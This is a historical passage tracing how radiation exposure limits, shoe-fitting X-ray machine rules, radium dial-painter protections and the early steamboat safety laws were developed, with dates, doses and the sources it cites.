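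The handbook gave no safe limit for radiation exposure. Instead, each worker was to wear a piece of dental film, half covered in lead foil, for 15 working days at least once every four months. If the uncovered half darkened noticeably, someone had to find the cause. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) reports that Public Health Service doctors had already tried dental film on the bureau's own radium staff in the early 1920s and found that the workers' foreheads were receiving large doses.

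### Why a dose limit needed an agreed unit

A rule about the thickness of lead is easy to check, but a limit on exposure requires an agreed way to measure radiation, which did not exist in the early 1920s. Doctors used tablets that changed colour, strips of photographic film, chemical solutions, and selenium cells, whose electrical resistance changed under X-rays. They had only rough rules for converting readings from one method to another.

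The French physicist Paul Villard had proposed a better method in 1908. X-rays knock electrons out of air molecules, which leaves the air electrically charged. Two metal plates with a voltage between them can collect that charge, and the amount collected shows how much radiation passed through the air. Few laboratories had used this method before 1920.

According to Taylor's *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)* (1958), the commission dates from the first international radiology congress in 1925, and its unit, the roentgen, dates from 1928. One roentgen is the amount of X-radiation that produces one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimetre of air at standard temperature and pressure.

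Laboratories then had to build instruments that agreed with one another. Harvard's early measuring chamber read 10 to 15 per cent too low, and the German national laboratory's read up to 15 per cent too low. In late 1929 Taylor compared the bureau's chamber with the one used at the Cleveland Clinic and found they agreed within about 2 per cent. From the start of 1930 the bureau offered to calibrate doctors' instruments. A hospital could now check its machines against a limit set elsewhere, which would have been nearly impossible five years earlier.

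### From reddened skin to a daily limit

Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist working in the United States, had proposed a tolerance dose before the roentgen existed. His unit, in a paper presented in 1924 and published in 1925, was the erythema dose, the amount of radiation that just reddens the skin. He used the tube's current and voltage, the filter, the distance and the time to estimate the exposure of doctors and technicians who worked behind shielding. They received about a tenth of an erythema dose each month, and he saw no injuries among them. For safety, he set the tolerance dose at a tenth of that amount.

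With an erythema dose of about 600 roentgens, a common later estimate, his limit converts as follows:

- A hundredth of an erythema dose a month: 600 ÷ 100 = 6 roentgens a month.
- Spread over 30 days: 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 roentgens a day.

The 600 figure was uncertain. Otto Glasser, a physicist at the Cleveland Clinic, asked American hospitals how many roentgens it took to redden skin, and their answers ranged from 250 to 4,000. Using those answers in the same calculation would give a daily limit anywhere between 0.08 and 1.3 roentgens.

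Gioacchino Failla, a physicist at New York's Memorial Hospital, pointed out that part of the disagreement came from timing. A dose of 1,200 roentgens in one sitting could redden the skin about as much as 2,400 spread over several weeks. The energy of the rays mattered too, so the number of roentgens alone did not determine the injury.

Taylor tried to settle the question by experimenting on himself. He exposed a patch of his thigh, about two inches across, three or four times at doses that seemed fairly high, but the skin did not redden. He concluded that the patch was too small, because in a larger area the surrounding tissue scatters extra radiation back to the skin. He stopped the experiment, and radiologists eventually accepted figures that a German researcher, Küstner, had obtained from many people.

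Sources disagree about when the first limits in roentgens appeared. According to the National Academies Press chapter *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the international and American committees had adopted the idea of a tolerance dose by 1931. The American handbook of that year, however, contains no figure. The chapter reports that the international committee set a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day in 1934 and that the American committee reduced it to 0.1 in 1936. Other histories date the American figure to 1934.

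The original American document, the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (July 1936), supports 1936 as the date of publication. It gives the "tolerance dose (0.1 r per day)" in a rule on shielding for the most powerful machines. The committee probably agreed on the number in 1934 and printed it two years later, which would explain both dates.

The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is probably partly due to how each committee measured the dose. The international figure of 0.2 applied at the surface of the body, where scattered radiation adds to the reading, and the American figure of 0.1 applied in open air. Scattering alone is unlikely to explain a factor of two, so rounding may account for some of the gap. There was no evidence that 0.1 was safe and 0.2 was unsafe.

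Neither limit accounted for harm that took decades to appear. Mutscheller's subjects looked healthy, but a cancer that takes 25 years to develop would not have shown up in his study. As evidence of such delayed effects accumulated after the Second World War, experts lowered the limits. A worker who received 0.1 roentgens on each of 300 working days would get 30 a year, and by 1958 the recommended maximum was equivalent to about 5 a year. In 1941, the American committee had also added a separate limit for radium lodged inside the body.

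Still, radiologists had good reason to follow the rules, because the rules protected them. Taylor writes that the profession was already keeping to its national recommendations in 1925. Such compliance was unlikely in shoe shops, where neither the salesman nor the customer belonged to a radiological society.

### How the shoe-fitting fluoroscope worked

A fluoroscope shows an X-ray image on a glowing screen, without film. The shop version was a wooden cabinet with an opening near the bottom for the customer's feet and three viewing ports on top. A child, a parent and the salesman could look down at the same time and see the bones of the feet inside the outline of the shoes.

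ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from a university consortium that keeps a collection of historical radiation equipment, describes the inside of these machines. The customer stood almost directly on top of an X-ray tube running at about 50,000 volts, with a one-millimetre sheet of aluminium in between. A timer could run from 5 to 45 seconds and was most often set to 20. Some machines had three intensity settings, with the lowest for children.

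Several people claimed to have invented the shoe-fitting X-ray machine. Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, probably has the best claim. He had used a similar device in the First World War to examine soldiers' feet without taking off their boots. He showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention in 1920, and shops were advertising it by that September. The machine cost about $900. By the early 1950s shops had about 10,000 machines in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

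The X-ray machine in shoe shops was mainly useful for selling shoes. According to Wisconsin 101, a history project, shoe trade magazines seldom claimed that it improved the fit, perhaps because it showed the foot only from above. They recommended it as a scientific way to back up the salesman's advice and move customers towards more expensive shoes. "Kiddies love it!" a Canadian trade journal wrote in 1947. One manufacturer instructed shops to face the machine towards the women's and children's departments, where sales were heaviest.

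Radiologists may have objected early on, apparently because they thought the machines lowered the dignity of their profession rather than because of the danger. In a 1978 letter, Peter Valaer recalled a chance meeting with Clarence Karrer, who said he had built such machines in Milwaukee around 1924 and that the Radiological Society of North America and some radiologists had asked him to stop for that reason. ORAU could confirm only parts of the story.

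### What customers and staff received

Taylor's colleague George Singer measured machines in several Washington shoe shops around 1940. He found fairly high radiation levels at the feet and much lower levels at the height of a child's trunk. The bureau considered even the low exposure unjustified, because the image gave the customer no useful information. An orthopaedic doctor and a podiatrist agreed, and every shop that Singer visited stopped using its machine. The bureau later referred the matter to the advisory committee and the American Medical Association, but shops elsewhere kept using theirs.

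The American Standards Association, a private body, set the first written limit in 1946. It allowed feet no more than 2 roentgens in a five-second exposure and a child no more than 12 such exposures a year, so a child's feet could receive up to 24 roentgens a year. The limit for X-ray workers was 0.1 roentgens a day, but it was meant to protect the whole body, including the blood-forming organs, which tolerate less radiation than feet do.

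In 1948 a survey of 43 machines in Detroit found that they delivered between 16 and 75 roentgens a minute to the feet. A 20-second fitting lasts a third of a minute, so the dose was:

- on the weakest machine, 16 ÷ 3 = about 5 roentgens
- on the strongest machine, 75 ÷ 3 = 25 roentgens

The standard allowed the feet 2 roentgens per exposure. The strongest shoe-fitting machine delivered just over 6 roentgens in five seconds, three times the limit, and one fitting on it exceeded a child's whole allowance for the year. The weakest machine met the limit for a five-second exposure, but at the usual setting of 20 seconds it delivered more than twice the limit.

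Other measurements that ORAU collected mostly agree. One review of late-1940s surveys gives 7 to 14 roentgens for a 20-second exposure, with more than 60 per cent of inspected machines over the limit. One set from 1949 reaches 5.8 roentgens a second, or 116 in a 20-second fitting. A customer who tried on five pairs of shoes at that rate would have received nearly 600 roentgens, enough to redden the skin.

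Staff were at greater risk, mainly because they used the machines often. In one set of measurements, scattered radiation five feet in front of a machine averaged 0.114 roentgens an hour. A salesman who stood there for fifteen 20-second fittings would have received about 0.01 roentgens that day, well below the tolerance dose. But many salespeople reached into the beam to squeeze the shoe, and their hands received far more.

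One saleswoman who had used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed inflamed skin on her hands. A shoe model was burned so badly that surgeons had to amputate her leg, according to a 1950 article in a safety magazine. ORAU knows of no reported injury to a customer, but that is weak evidence that customers were safe, because a doctor who saw a child with abnormal bone growth, or a cancer that appeared decades later, would have had little reason to ask about shoe shops.

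### From a voluntary limit to state bans

The American Standards Association's limit also helped manufacturers sell the machines. In the late 1940s the makers of the Adrian machine advertised that it was "in full compliance" with the association's requirements and carried a seal from *Parents' Magazine*. The bureau had concluded a few years earlier that there was no good reason for any exposure. The 1946 standard allowed the practice to continue if the dose was low enough, but most of the machines inspectors tested did not meet that condition.

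New York State adopted similar limits in 1948, and other states and cities followed. The manufacturers worried about meeting different rules in each place, so they asked a national association of government industrial hygienists to write a uniform standard. The hygienists published one in 1950, and the manufacturers began mentioning it in their advertisements. That November, Milwaukee, home of the largest American manufacturer, regulated where shops could put the machines and how they could use them.

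By the early 1950s, the hygienists, the American College of Surgeons and the American College of Radiology had all warned against continued use of X-ray machines in shoe shops. According to Ballard, the FDA had recommended by 1953 that shops not use the machines on children.

Local governments then set rules that an ordinary shop could hardly meet. The District of Columbia allowed only a licensed physiotherapist to operate a machine, and a few years later Massachusetts required a licensed physician. In 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban the machines.

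Wisconsin 101 reports that 34 states had banned shoe-fitting X-ray machines by 1960, but another often-repeated figure is 33 states by 1970. The total should not have fallen as more states acted, so the two counts probably used different definitions. A rule like the one in Massachusetts did not formally ban the machines, but few shoe shops could afford to employ a doctor. If one historian counted such rules as bans and another did not, both figures could be roughly right. About two-thirds of the states seem to have banned or effectively banned the machines by the 1960s.

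The bans may not have been the main reason the machines disappeared. Wisconsin 101 argues that shops gave them up because they had begun to put off well-informed customers. ORAU gives more credit to regulation and pressure from insurance companies, and also cites a survey in which salesmen regarded the machine as a gimmick. Britain and Canada allow a rough comparison, because historians searched for laws against the machines there and found none, yet by 1970 shops used them only to a limited extent. Customers and shopkeepers could evidently end most of the trade without a ban, though a law may have ended it sooner. A few machines survived even in the United States, where Ballard reports one still in use in Boston in the early 1970s.

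### Colour televisions and the Act of 1968

Congress passed a general law on radiation from consumer products only after a problem with televisions. A television picture tube fires electrons at a screen, and electrons produce X-rays when they hit glass or metal at high enough voltage. Colour sets used higher voltages than black-and-white ones. In May 1967 General Electric announced that roughly 100,000 of its large colour sets could be giving off too much X-ray radiation. The main source was a faulty voltage-regulating tube, which sent a beam of X-rays towards the floor.

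Nobody had documented an injury from these television sets, but families sat in front of them for hours every day and, unlike doctors or shoe salesmen, did not know they were using an X-ray source. After hearings, Congress passed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act, which President Johnson signed on 18 October 1968.

The Act required the federal government to set safety standards for electronic products that emit radiation. Manufacturers had to tell buyers about defects, as car makers did under the 1966 Act, and had to repair the defective product, replace it or refund its cost. The first standard, for televisions, applied to sets made from January 1970. It limited leakage to 0.5 milliroentgens an hour, measured five centimetres from the set. Salespeople standing five feet from a shoe-fitting machine had received radiation at more than 200 times that rate while the machine was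 running.

Televisions had a binding federal standard less than three years after the company's announcement. Officials could move fast because radiation scientists had already agreed on the unit of measurement, the instruments and a suitable limit. The same law also led to the first federal standard for new diagnostic X-ray machines, but more slowly. That standard took effect in August 1974.

### The five dates for X-ray machines

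| Date | Clinics | Shoe shops |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1896 | 1920 |
| First known harm | 1896: burns | 1896 for X-rays in general; by 1950 for these machines |
| First written standard | 1913 in Germany, 1915 in Britain, 1922 in the United States | 1946: American Standards Association |
| First law | 1968: federal Act (some states acted earlier) | 1948: New York State |
| First binding safety requirement | 1974: federal standard for new diagnostic machines (some states acted earlier) | 1948: New York State's dose limits |
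| | | 1957: first outright ban, in Pennsylvania |

In clinics, the first written standard for X-ray safety came 17 years after the first sales and the first burns. The first American standard came after 26 years, a daily exposure limit in roentgens after about 40, and a binding federal standard for the equipment after 78.

The first written standard for shoe-fitting X-ray machines came 26 years after they were first sold, the first binding standard after 28 years, and the first ban after 37. The 1946 and 1948 limits came before the 1950 report of injuries from the machines, so for this product they were partly precautionary. But they came 50 and 52 years after the first X-ray burns.

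## Radium in watch-dial paint and tonics

Radium burned the hands of the scientists who worked with it, and by 1920 they had learned to protect themselves, much as X-ray doctors had. In the same years, factories paid young women to paint watch dials with radium and taught them to shape the brush with their lips. The United States had no published limit on how much radium a worker could carry in her body until 1941, 28 years after the American luminous-paint trade began to grow.

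### Why swallowed radium is dangerous

Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so some of what a person swallows ends up in the bones. There it gives off alpha particles, heavy fragments of atoms that travel only a very short distance through tissue. The skin stops alpha particles that come from outside the body, so they do little harm, but those given off inside a bone release all their energy into nearby cells. Radium-226, the most common form, takes 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the dose continues for life.

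About a fifth of the radium that a person swallows enters the blood, and the body gets rid of most of that too. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the largest American study of radium in people, gives a formula based on hospital patients whom doctors had injected with known amounts. The fraction still in the body after *t* days is 0.54 × *t*^−0.52:

- After one year: 0.54 × 365^−0.52 = about 0.025, or 2.5 per cent.
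- After 20 years: 0.54 × 7,305^−0.52 = about 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Someone with one microgram (a millionth of a gram) in her bones after 20 years had therefore once absorbed nearly 200 micrograms.

Radium injuries took years to appear. Jaw disease and anaemia usually appeared within 5 to 10 years of starting work, and cancers of the bone and head took from 5 to more than 50 years. Many of the workers had left the factory by then, and their doctors had little reason to ask about their factory work.

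### What radium scientists knew by 1920

Noah Dorsey ran the radium section of the Bureau of Standards, which measured almost all the radium sold in the United States. After burning his hands, he introduced body shields and forceps for moving tubes of radium. Coursey reports that Elizabeth Hughes, who joined the section in 1919, learned of the danger as soon as she arrived. By 1925 the bureau also used lead screens and regularly counted workers' blood cells, and it sent anyone with abnormal counts on holiday until they recovered.

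These precautions dealt with radiation from outside the body. Radium taken by mouth had a good reputation, and some experts took it themselves. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the main New Jersey dial company, drank some to see how quickly it would leave his body. The Public Health Service doctors who studied the bureau's staff in 1922 and 1923 suspected damage to bone marrow, but did not realise that radium would settle in bone as calcium does.

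The scientists knew enough to justify testing lip-pointing before hundreds of teenagers took it up, though their use of forceps doesn't prove they knew the practice could kill.

### Painting the dials

A New York clock company had sold a few luminous products by 1913, when Sabin von Sochocky, a physician from Ukraine, developed a paint in which radium made zinc sulphide glow. He sold about 2,000 watches and then helped found the firm that became the U.S. Radium Corporation. The First World War brought large orders for instrument dials, and the company's plant in Orange, New Jersey, employed as many as 250 women, some only 15. By 1920, according to ORAU's *Radium Girls*, manufacturers were also putting luminous paint on theatre seat numbers, fish bait and the eyes of toy dolls. U.S. Radium sold a home kit for $3.

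The numerals were tiny and the hairs of a wet brush tended to separate, so painters drew the brush between their lips to bring it back to a point. The pay was good, supervisors said the practice was safe, and some instructors swallowed paint to prove it.

*Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) repeats one painter's recollection that von Sochocky, passing through the room in 1918, told her not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her sick. In 1919 the company gave the painters cloths for shaping their brushes, then took them away because they wasted paint, and radium cost about $100,000 a gram. A safer method already existed. European painters used an oil-based paint that they could apply with a glass rod or metal pen, which is probably why they escaped the same illnesses.

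An experiment in the mid-1920s gives some idea of how much paint the painters swallowed. Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist at Columbia University, collected cloths from a factory where painters used them instead of their lips to point their brushes, and found that each cloth took up about half a gram of paint a day. Estimates of the radium in that much paint range from 2.5 to 17 micrograms. If a painter who used her lips swallowed the same amount, and a fifth of the radium entered her blood, she absorbed 0.5 to 3.4 micrograms every working day.

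### The illness and the company's experts

Amelia Maggia had painted dials in Orange, New Jersey, for four years when her mouth began to hurt. Her teeth fell out, and her jawbone broke when her dentist touched it lightly. She died in 1922. In January 1923 a chemist consulting for the state's Department of Labor suggested in writing that radium was making the painters ill, and in 1924 the dentist Theodor Blum published a case of what he called "radium jaw".

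The company asked Cecil Drinker and his colleagues at Harvard to investigate. They reported in June 1924 that radium was the likely cause. The company objected to publication, and the report did not appear until 1925. By then the company had turned to Flinn, who concluded in 1926 that dial painting was not hazardous. A year later he described a painter in Connecticut who had broken her thigh bone without falling and had about 100 micrograms of radium in her body. In 1928 he accepted that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble".

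Harrison Martland, the medical examiner for the county that included Orange, had reached that conclusion three years earlier. In June 1925 the company's chief chemist, Edwin Leman, died of anaemia, and Martland found radium in his organs. Von Sochocky, who had left the company, helped with the tests and suggested examining the dial painters too. Martland found that von Sochocky was also radioactive. Von Sochocky died in 1928.

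Martland's main instrument was the electroscope, a metal box containing a strip of gold leaf. An electric charge pushes the leaf outwards, and radiation lets the charge leak away, so the leaf falls faster when radium is near. He placed one 18 inches above the chest of Sarah Maillefer, a dial painter who was dying. He also tested her breath, because radium decays into radon, a gas that is partly exhaled. After her death he burned samples of her bones and measured the radiation from the ash. The chest and breath tests let doctors detect radium in a living patient instead of inferring the cause of her illness from her job.

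The company still resisted. In a June 1928 letter to New York's health commissioner that did not mention Martland, its president wrote that the company had hired "cripples" for this easy work as "an act of kindness on our part", and that the public now blamed radium for whatever those workers suffered from.

Most factories stopped lip-pointing between 1925 and 1927, after the deaths, lawsuits and newspaper stories, though no safety standard required them to. An officer of Radium Dial, the largest dial-painting firm in Illinois, said in 1925 that it was practically impossible to keep workers from lip-pointing.

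### The lawsuit of 1927 and 1928

In May 1927 the lawyer Raymond Berry sued U.S. Radium for five former painters: Grace Fryer, Katherine Schaub, Edna Hussman, and two of Amelia Maggia's sisters, Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice. (Cowen, in *New Jersey's 'Radium Girls' and the NIST-Trained Scientist*, dates the suit to 1925, when other painters sued.) The company argued that the women had waited too long to sue. Fryer had left the factory in 1920 and learned from Martland only in July 1925 that radium was making her ill. Under an ordinary time limit, her claim could expire before she knew she had one.

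Berry persuaded the Maggia family to have Amelia's body exhumed in October 1927. Chemists estimated that it contained 48.4 micrograms of radium, 99 per cent of it in the skeleton.

He hired Hughes to test the living women. She had left the Bureau of Standards to work for U.S. Radium and had then become a housewife. Each woman breathed for about five minutes through bottles that removed moisture and dust, and the remaining gas passed into an electroscope, whose leaf fell at least twice as fast as normal. In court in April 1928, the company's lawyer attacked Hughes's qualifications and pressed her to admit that she could not say exactly how much radium this indicated. Hughes then had the women blow on a screen of pure zinc sulphide. The screen, viewed under a microscope in the dark, flashed for all five.

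Flinn, Schlundt and a company vice-president had just made their own measurements and found no radium. Flinn had held the electroscope two to three feet from each woman, with a table screening part of her body. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance from 18 inches to three feet cuts the reading to about a quarter, even without a table. That November, Gioacchino Failla, the hospital physicist who had worked on X-ray doses, joined the company's scientists for another test and found all five women radioactive.

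By then the case had been settled. The company had asked for a delay until after the summer because its experts would be abroad, and newspapers accused it of waiting for the women to die. On 4 June 1928 the women accepted $10,000 each, a pension of $600 a year and payment of their doctors' bills, and the company admitted no liability. Berry later said that the judge who arranged the settlement had a financial interest in the company.

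Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a dial company owed its painters protection. Ten years later Catherine Donohue, a former Radium Dial worker in Illinois, had to bring much the same case. She died in July 1938, aged 35, and the final ruling in her favour came that October.

### A voluntary conference and a slow report

The Public Health Service did not want to confront the radium industry, but under pressure from the public and from Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, it held a one-day conference in Washington on 20 December 1928. Companies attended voluntarily. The participants agreed to form two committees, one to write codes of safe practice and the other to consider rules for the workforce.

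The Labor Department was blunter in its 1929 report, which covered 31 workplaces and counted 23 deaths from radioactive materials and 19 living people who were ill. The department argued that the public did not need luminous dials and that the country should prohibit their manufacture and import. It also set out guidelines for protecting workers in the meantime. Toohey writes in *The Saga of the Radium Dial Painters* that the department forbade brush-tipping that year, but Argonne's account of the report describes only recommendations.

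Public Health Service physicists tested hundreds of workers between June 1929 and March 1930 and published the results in autumn 1933. They made 28 recommendations. Painters who had started before 1927 had up to 11.3 micrograms of radium in their bodies, and those who had started later had up to 3.5 micrograms. Ending lip-pointing had helped a great deal, but workers were still taking in radium, probably in part by breathing dust.

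The physicists did not set a limit for radium in the body, and they would have had trouble checking a strict one. Their gamma-ray measurements had a probable error of 0.3 micrograms, and people who had never worked with radium gave readings as high as 0.8 micrograms.

### Radithor and other tonics

People drank radium tonics deliberately, often on medical advice. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for drinking and injection in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. One New York physician claimed to have given 6,000 intravenous radium treatments. The approval made drinking radium for health respectable, though it did not endorse every radium drink on the market.

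The best-known drink was Radithor, which William Bailey began selling from East Orange, New Jersey, around 1925. Each small bottle contained distilled water and about two micrograms of radium. By 1930 he had sold about 400,000 bottles at a dollar each.

Radithor, Bailey's radium water, really was radioactive, so the 1906 law against false labels did not stop its sale. The same law prohibited selling plain water as radium water, even though plain water was far less dangerous. Bailey's medical claims were illegal only if he meant to defraud his customers, and he apparently believed in his product, since scientists who exhumed his body in 1970 found that it contained 1.1 micrograms of radium.

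Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh businessman and former national golf champion, injured his arm in late 1927 when he fell from his berth on a train. A specialist prescribed Radithor. Byers liked it and drank about 1,400 bottles. Then his teeth fell out and his jaw decayed, and he died on 31 March 1932.

The Federal Trade Commission had already ordered Bailey's company, in December 1931, to stop advertising Radithor as harmless or as a treatment for disease. The order covered the company's claims, not the radium in the product. Byers's death did more to end the trade, because newspapers and magazines across the country reported it.

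Byers's remains also suggest that early radium measurements could be too high. The chemists who examined him in 1932 estimated that his body contained 74 micrograms of radium, but a second examination in 1965 found 6.1. Radithor also contained radium-228, a shorter-lived form that had mostly decayed by 1965, but this probably explains only part of the difference. One of those chemists had also measured the radium in Amelia Maggia's bones. If that measurement was too high by the same factor of twelve, her bones still contained about 4 micrograms.

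### How Robley Evans measured radium in living people

Byers's death alarmed health officials in Los Angeles, where many companies made radium cures. They asked the physicist Robert Millikan for advice, and he sent them to Robley Evans, a student who was finishing his doctorate. *Robley Evans in the Wild West* (Health Physics Society Newsletter, 1996) traces Evans's interest in radium poisoning to that visit. Evans moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1934 and spent most of his career on the subject.

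Evans added together the results of the two existing tests because each missed part of the radon that radium constantly produces in the body. Some of the radon leaves in the breath, where a breath test can detect it. The rest decays inside the body into substances that give off gamma rays, which a gamma-ray test can detect.

For the gamma rays he had the patient lie curved in an arc, so that every part of the body was about a metre from the detector. He took four readings:

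1. with the patient facing the detector
2. with the patient facing away
3. with a known amount of radium behind the patient
4. with the known radium alone

From these he could calculate how strongly the body absorbed the rays, how deep the radium lay and how the detector responded. His detector was probably at least ten times as sensitive as the best electroscopes. One woman who had painted dials from 1922 to 1929 still had 9.7 micrograms of radium in her body seven years later, with an uncertainty of only 0.5 micrograms.

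### The limit of 1941

The first American handbooks on radium safety were for hospital staff who handled sealed tubes, and did not deal with dial painting. The Bureau of Standards published one in 1934 and a revision in 1938. The revision, *Radium Protection* (National Bureau of Standards, 1938), covered lead screens, blood counts and holidays, and advised against hiring anyone with dirty nails, who might be careless with his hands. The 1934 edition gave no rules for very large quantities of radium because, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, too few people had experience with them.

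The approach of war made a safety standard more urgent because the armed forces would need many luminous dials. In 1940 Captain Charles Stephenson of the Navy pressed Evans for a standard and pressed the bureau to take charge of it. A nine-member committee chaired by the bureau's Leon Curtiss began work. Its members included Evans, Martland, Failla and Flinn, as well as representatives of the Navy, the Labor Department and the radium industry.

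The committee had good measurements of radium in 27 people. The seven with 0.5 micrograms or less in their bodies had no symptoms, while the 20 with between 1.2 and 23 micrograms were all ill. Evans proposed setting the limit at a level the members would be comfortable with if the worker were their own wife or daughter, and asked each man whether he would accept 0.1 micrograms. They all agreed. The National Bureau of Standards published *Safe handling of radioactive luminous compound* (Handbook H27) on 2 May 1941.

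The limit of 0.1 micrograms was a fifth of the highest amount found in anyone without symptoms and a twelfth of the lowest amount found in anyone who was ill. Maggia's 48.4 micrograms was 484 times the limit. The sample was small, at 27 people, and some of the seven healthy ones could still have developed cancer. But the committee had also built in a second margin, since the 27 had carried radium for many years and had once had much more of it than Evans found, whereas a worker was never to exceed 0.1 micrograms.

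The handbook was not legally binding. Coursey calls it federal guidance, and the bureau could not inspect factories or fine their owners. But a company that wanted Navy contracts had an obvious reason to comply, and could now check whether it was complying. By 1950 the bureau was testing 900 breath samples a year.

The handbook was published just before a hiring boom. Of the former dial workers whom Argonne identified but never measured, 35 started between 1935 and 1939, and 804 between 1940 and 1944. For these wartime workers, the limit was set in advance, although the evidence for it came from the victims of the previous boom.

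Scientists also used the limit for plutonium, which nobody had yet swallowed or inhaled in quantity. Toohey sets out the reasoning. An atom of plutonium releases a bit less than half as much alpha energy in the body as an atom of radium and its decay products, which would allow about twice the amount. But plutonium stays on the surface of bone, where its energy does roughly five times as much harm. The limit in units of radioactivity was therefore 0.1 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 microcuries. (For radium-226, one microcurie is the same as one microgram.)

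### What happened to the workers

Argonne and other laboratories eventually measured about 2,400 people who had taken in radium, and followed most of them for decades. Toohey gives the number of bone tumours in one group of 759 dial workers, according to how much radium had entered their blood:

| Radium that entered the blood (microcuries) | Workers | With bone tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
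| 2,500 or more | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 1,000–2,499 | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| 500–999 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 250–499 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| 100–249 | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| Under 100 | 644 | 0 | 0% |

By the formula given earlier, someone who absorbed 100 microcuries would have about 0.5 left after 20 years, five times the limit. This strongly supports the committee's choice. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, a record of congressional hearings, reports a similar result for people with 0.01 to 0.1 microcuries in their bodies: 80 of 90 had no visible bone damage, and none had a malignant tumour.

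The row of 644 workers is weaker evidence than it appears. Even if the true risk were about 1 in 200, a group of that size could by chance have had no tumours. Scientists could also measure only the people they found, who were mostly survivors. Excluding deaths with radium tumours, 188 of the measured workers had died, compared with 308 expected from ordinary death rates. In a comparable group of 476 unmeasured workers, 267 had died, compared with 152 expected. Another 27 unmeasured workers died with radium tumours, but the table omits them because nobody knows how much radium they had absorbed.

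The two groups together had 455 deaths, against a predicted 460. So apart from the 74 workers who died with radium tumours, dial workers as a whole seem to have died at about the normal rate. Argonne likewise concludes that most people who took in radium suffered no recognisable harm. It is still uncertain whether any amount is safe, and Martinez and colleagues are now tracing the deaths of 3,276 dial workers up to 2019 to estimate the risk better.

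Argonne found no radium-caused cancer in anyone who had entered the industry after 1925. The 1941 limit cannot explain this for people hired in the 15 years before it. The main reason is that painters stopped lip-pointing, a change that cost the companies little more than some wasted paint.

### The five dates for radium

| Date | Dial paint | Tonics |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1913 (a few earlier products) | By 1914; Radithor in about 1925 |
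| First known harm | 1922: death of Amelia Maggia, traced to radium in 1927 | 1932: death of Eben Byers |
| First written standard | 1929: Labor Department guidelines | 1938: Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| | 1941: limit on radium in the body | |
| First law | No federal law by 1941 | 1906: general drug law, covering labels |
| First binding safety requirement | No federal requirement by 1941 | 1938: proof of safety for new drugs |

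For dial paint, the first written guidelines came 16 years after the first sales and 7 years after Maggia's death. The limit on radium in the body came 28 years after the first sales and 19 years after her death, and a binding federal rule came later. For tonics, the requirement to prove safety came at least 24 years after the first sales, 13 years after Radithor appeared and 6 years after Byers died.

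## Steamboats, aircraft and recombinant DNA as further tests

In the five main cases, laws came sooner when many people died at once, and companies supported rules when accidents were costing them money. Expert warnings alone seldom led to binding rules. These patterns may not hold beyond those five cases, so this section tests them on three others. Steamboat explosions killed dozens of people at a time, American aircraft makers asked Congress to regulate them, and biologists wrote rules for gene splicing before anyone was hurt.

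### Steamboats and the Act of 1838

Robert Fulton began commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. In June 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River and killed seven people. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) treats this as the first recorded explosion on the western rivers.

In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour, killing more than a third of the 34 people aboard, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A House committee reported a bill, but Congress ran out of time to act on it. Alabama passed a law in 1826, and Louisiana and Kentucky followed in the 1830s. The legal historian Mashaw (2008) reports that these laws did little, partly because federal courts would not apply a state's rules to boats passing through from other states.

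Congress also did not know what to require. In 1832 a House committee doubted that legislators understood boilers well enough to say how to build them. By then the Treasury had hired the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

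On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the Ohio, exploded near Cincinnati. White gives 81 deaths and Langlois and colleagues give 151. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law 73 days later, on 7 July. Brockman's book on the law lists a bill proposed in December 1837. The Senate had passed a bill before the explosion, and the explosion led the House to pass it too.

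The Act required each boat to be inspected once a year and its boilers every six months. A federal judge chose the inspectors, who needed no particular qualification, and the boat's owner paid them five dollars for each certificate. The Act did not define a safe boiler. In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported that judges knew little about the people they appointed, and that captains could look along the river for a lenient inspector.

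One of the few specific rules, which required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, may have caused explosions. On many boats the engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. With steam escaping through the valve and no new water coming in, the water level could fall until the fire was heating bare metal, which weakened it.

The Act's penalties did not work either. Captains and engineers could go to prison for manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, but federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and six of those convicted had all or part of the penalty remitted.

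Insurers, who later wrote the first wiring rules, did not take on that role for steamboats, although Burke hoped they would. Mashaw reports that by 1842 they had stopped covering steamboats for losses from boiler explosions, so they no longer had a financial reason to prevent the explosions.

### The Act of 1852

The *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, after racing another boat, and at least seventy people died. President Fillmore signed a much stronger steamboat law 33 days later, but the bill was almost certainly already before Congress when the boat burned. Engineers in Pittsburgh had petitioned for it that year, and many of its 43 sections were about boilers, which had little to do with a fire. A report to the U.S. Congress in 1840 had said that the 1838 Act helped to some degree but "falls far short", and the Senate committee responsible had recommended much of what became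 law in 1852, including many of the technical rules.

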